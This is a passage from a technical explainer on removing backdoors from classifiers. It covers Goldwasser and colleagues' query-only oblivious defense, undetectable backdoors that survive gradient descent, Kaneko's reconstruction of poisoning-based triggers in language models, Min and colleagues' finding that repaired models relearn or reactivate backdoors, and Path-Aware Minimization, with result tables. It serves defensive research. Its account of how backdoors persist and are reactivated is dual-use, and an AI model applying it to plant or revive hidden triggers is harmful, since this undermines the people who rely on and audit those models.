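or 1.2 percentage points of clean accuracy. If it guessed evenly among ten classes, it would get a tenth of them right and lose 1.08 points. More data can't help, because nothing else in these images identifies the ship.

The loss also depends on what the defender means by removal. A photograph of a car with a triangle added still shows wheels and windows. A model could rely on the triangle only when it has no other evidence, which would keep the 1.2 points and still classify the triggered car correctly. The true-label forgetting term allows this, but a strict requirement that the triangle never change a prediction does not. Under the true-label term, a loss is unavoidable only if some triggered images look just like clean images with a different label.

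The never-poisoned twin would also learn to recognise distant sails. So if a defender wants the repaired model to behave like the twin, the overlap between the trigger and real sails doesn't reduce accuracy, but the defender has to accept that the model will sometimes label a white triangle "ship".

Theory gives a reason to expect little overlap for many artificial triggers. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) shows that in logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input value, some backdoored weights lie close to the clean ones if a strong trigger occupies features that hardly vary in clean data, such as a blank corner. The reason is the curvature of the clean loss, which for the weight on one pixel is the average of p(1 − p)x², where x is the pixel's value and p is the predicted probability. If the pixel is zero in every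 clean image, the curvature is zero, and the quadratic cost formula gives a removal that doesn't raise the clean loss. But plain fine-tuning won't find this removal, because the clean gradient for that weight is also zero.

Triggers based on natural patterns are harder to remove. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* that some of them survive distillation on clean data, with an attack success rate of about 95% to 99% in the student model.

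### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that for certain tasks a defender can remove any backdoor, even an undetectable one, with a known limit on the error of the result. The defender only queries the suspect model, without using gradient descent or inspecting the weights.

The idea comes from programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three answers has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know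 which inputs the program gets wrong.

The main theorem concerns two-class tasks whose inputs are lists of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such a list can be written as a weighted sum of products of its entries. For example, let the true label be +1 if x₁ and x₂ are both +1, and −1 otherwise. This rule equals

−½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂

The weights in the sum are the function's Fourier coefficients. A function is τ-heavy if every coefficient is either zero or at least τ in size, so this rule is 0.5-heavy. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs are also heavy, though usually with a smaller τ.

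The method has three steps:

1. Query the suspect model and list the products that have large coefficients in it. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool from cryptography, does this efficiently.
2. Estimate the coefficient of each listed product from the defender's own labelled examples.
3. Add up the products with their new coefficients and use the sign of the sum as the predicted label.

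The attacker can affect only the list, because the new classifier's coefficients come from the defender's examples. If the suspect model is accurate enough, each of its coefficients is within τ/3 of its value in the true rule. A coefficient that is at least τ in the true rule is then at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, while one that is zero in the true rule is at most τ/3. The algorithm separates these two groups, so it produces the same list whatever the attacker did, and the new classifier doesn't depend on the backdoor.

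If the suspect model's error rate is at most ε₀, the defender can choose any limit above 4ε₀, and the new classifier's error rate will be below it except with negligible probability. A limit closer to 4ε₀ requires more labelled examples. The factor of four arises because the proof uses squared error, and predicting +1 when the label is −1 gives a squared error of 4. For tasks scored by squared error, the limit can be just above the original error. These are upper limits, so they don't imply that removal must reduce accuracy.

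The guarantee requires three conditions:

- The suspect model's error rate is at most (τ/12)². The defender can test this with labelled examples.
- Every possible input is equally likely.
- The true labels differ from those of some τ-heavy rule on at most a share ε₀ of inputs. In general, the defender has to assume this.

Even for the simple two-input rule, the suspect model's error rate can be at most 0.17%, which gives a limit of just over 0.69% for the new classifier. With τ = 0.1, the suspect model can make at most seven errors in 100,000. Image classifiers don't meet these conditions, because photographs aren't random lists of +1s and −1s, and most of the CIFAR-10 models in the earlier experiments had error rates above 5%.

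Goldwasser and colleagues also correct single predictions when the true output is a number that depends almost linearly on the input. The defender chooses two points on a line through the input, extrapolates from the model's outputs there, and takes the median over many repetitions. Each point on its own is a uniformly random input, so the attacker can't have corrupted many of them without making the model visibly inaccurate. This method requires no labelled examples, but extrapolation magnifies errors. To guarantee a prediction within δ of the right value, the model's error must be at most δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the model's error must be 61,440 times smaller than the error allowed in the corrected prediction.

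No such method can work efficiently for every task. If the labels follow no pattern, neither a query to the model nor a labelled example reveals anything about other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the defender then needs about as many queries and examples as learning from scratch would. Their argument doesn't cover defenders who can read the weights, as gradient descent requires, but they cite a similar result for that case by Paul Christiano and others, which relies on cryptographic assumptions.

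### Backdoors that persist under gradient descent

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who receives a model from an untrusted supplier and runs a few iterations of gradient descent on it, hoping to disrupt any backdoor with much less work than full training. The paper shows that this may have little effect, because some backdoors persist under gradient-based updates. If standard cryptography is secure, these backdoors are also undetectable to anyone who can only query the model. The paper describes other backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who reads the weights, but leaves open whether those can persist too.

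This result is about what an attacker who controls the model can achieve in principle. It means there is no guarantee that a little gradient descent will clean every model. It doesn't imply that ordinary backdoors such as BadNets or Blended persist, and many of the earlier experiments removed them.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can only add poisoned examples is more limited. If information about the trigger enters training only through the labels of those examples, training is a procedure for learning the rule that determines which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with the weights and as many labelled observations as the attacker used can run the same procedure and reconstruct that rule. In tests on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

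Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing the backdoor's rule, not removing the backdoor. A reconstructed rule would help a defender find triggered examples for a forgetting term, but the defender must already have representative examples to reconstruct it.

### Whether a removed backdoor returns

A low ASR shows that the trigger no longer works on the repaired model, but traces of the backdoor may remain in the weights. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested for such traces by training repaired models further. For CIFAR-10, they trained for five epochs on 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the target label, and the rest were clean. So few examples should not be enough to teach the backdoor again if nothing of it remained.

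Their two controls were a model that had never been poisoned and a backdoored model repaired with the attacker's actual trigger and correct labels, a method they call exact purification.

The table gives the ASR, in per cent, before and after this retuning for ResNet-18 models with 5% poisoned training data. BTI is a trigger-inversion method. The label-consistent attack poisons images without changing their labels.

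| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 8.12 | 0.61 / 1.26 | 0.81 / 1.33 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 / 1.08 | 3.37 / 4.93 | 0.53 / 2.47 | 0.52 / 0.41 |
| ANP | 4.24 / 100 | 0.30 / 54.93 | 0.44 / 82.74 | 0.92 / 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 / 100 | 5.77 / 100 | 1.63 / 93.99 | 2.49 / 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 / 100 | 2.01 / 78.93 | 4.80 / 72.20 | 3.14 / 97.91 |
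| Feature shift tuning | 0.78 / 100 | 0.81 / 99.87 | 0.63 / 85.53 | 0.41 / 90.36 |
| BTI | 1.08 / 100 | 0.00 / 99.8 | 2.46 / 68.57 | 2.64 / 99.97 |

Every practical method left a model that quickly relearned the backdoor, which could not be predicted from the initial attack success rate (ASR). Feature shift tuning reduced the ASR to below 1% for all four attacks, matching or beating exact purification on three of them, but after retuning its ASR averaged about 94%.

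The controls are essential because the result depends on the number of triggered images. Min and colleagues used five for BadNets because ten would also have significantly raised the ASR of a clean model. For Blended, one triggered image among 1,000 was enough. The test measures how easily a model relearns a backdoor, and doesn't show that the backdoor still worked before retuning. Its result matters most to someone who will continue training the model on data an attacker could influence.

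Keeping a repaired model's weights unchanged does not fully protect it either. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors by making further small changes to triggered images, which raised the ASR by an average of about 66 percentage points. When they prepared the changes against one repair method and used them on models repaired with other methods, the average ASR was 32.1%. The same changes had little effect on models that had never been poisoned.

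### Moving further from the backdoored model

To explain why exact purification lasts, Min and colleagues measured the ASR along the straight line between the backdoored weights and the repaired ones. For the practical methods, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture, whereas for exact purification it stayed low until their share passed 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that the practical methods stop too close to the backdoored model along this path.

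As with D3, distance alone is probably not the whole explanation, because the backdoors also returned after feature shift tuning. Exact purification has the advantage of using the real trigger to set the direction of the change.

Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), uses triggers reconstructed by BTI. Each training step has four parts:

1. Find the direction from the current weights W back to the backdoored weights W₀.
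2. Move a distance ρ in that direction, to W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖.
3. At this point, compute the gradient of the loss on clean images and on images with the reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels.
4. Return to W and take a gradient descent step with that gradient.

The backdoor is partly active again at the point in step 2, so the gradient there is larger. Suppose the loss on a triggered image is ln(1 + e^(3 − w)), where w is the distance from the backdoored weights. At w = 6, the gradient's size is 0.05, and ordinary training has almost stopped. At w = 4, two units closer to the backdoored model, it is 0.27. PAM applies this larger gradient at w = 6, so the model moves away from the backdoored weights more than five times as fast.

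The next table compares PAM with exact purification at a poisoning rate of 5%. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over four attacks. The figures for the other datasets omit the label-consistent attack, which didn't work reliably on them.

| Dataset | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after exact purification | Accuracy after PAM | ASR after retuning: exact / PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.57% | 93.52% | 92.68% | 2.22% / 4.55% |
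| CIFAR-100 | 78.83% | 76.78% | 75.56% | 0.50% / 0.95% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 73.10% | 70.75% | 68.23% | 0.88% / 7.48% |

PAM made the backdoors much harder to relearn, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet. The paper describes the loss as around 2%, which fits only CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, BTI alone left almost the same accuracy, 92.63%, so PAM's extra protection barely changed it. Feature shift tuning kept 93.98%, about 1.3 points more than PAM, but its removal was less lasting.

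On CIFAR-10, overlap can't explain these losses. The never-poisoned model had 95.07% clean accuracy and an ASR below 1% for all four triggers, so a model can combine high accuracy with a low ASR. Exact purification lost about a point even though it used the real trigger. Better optimisation or more clean data could in principle recover that accuracy without bringing the backdoor back.

PAM also needs a value for ρ, and a larger one gives more protection but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for the other two attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose ρ this way. They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set minimum, such as 92%, and report that results change little once ρ exceeds 0.3.
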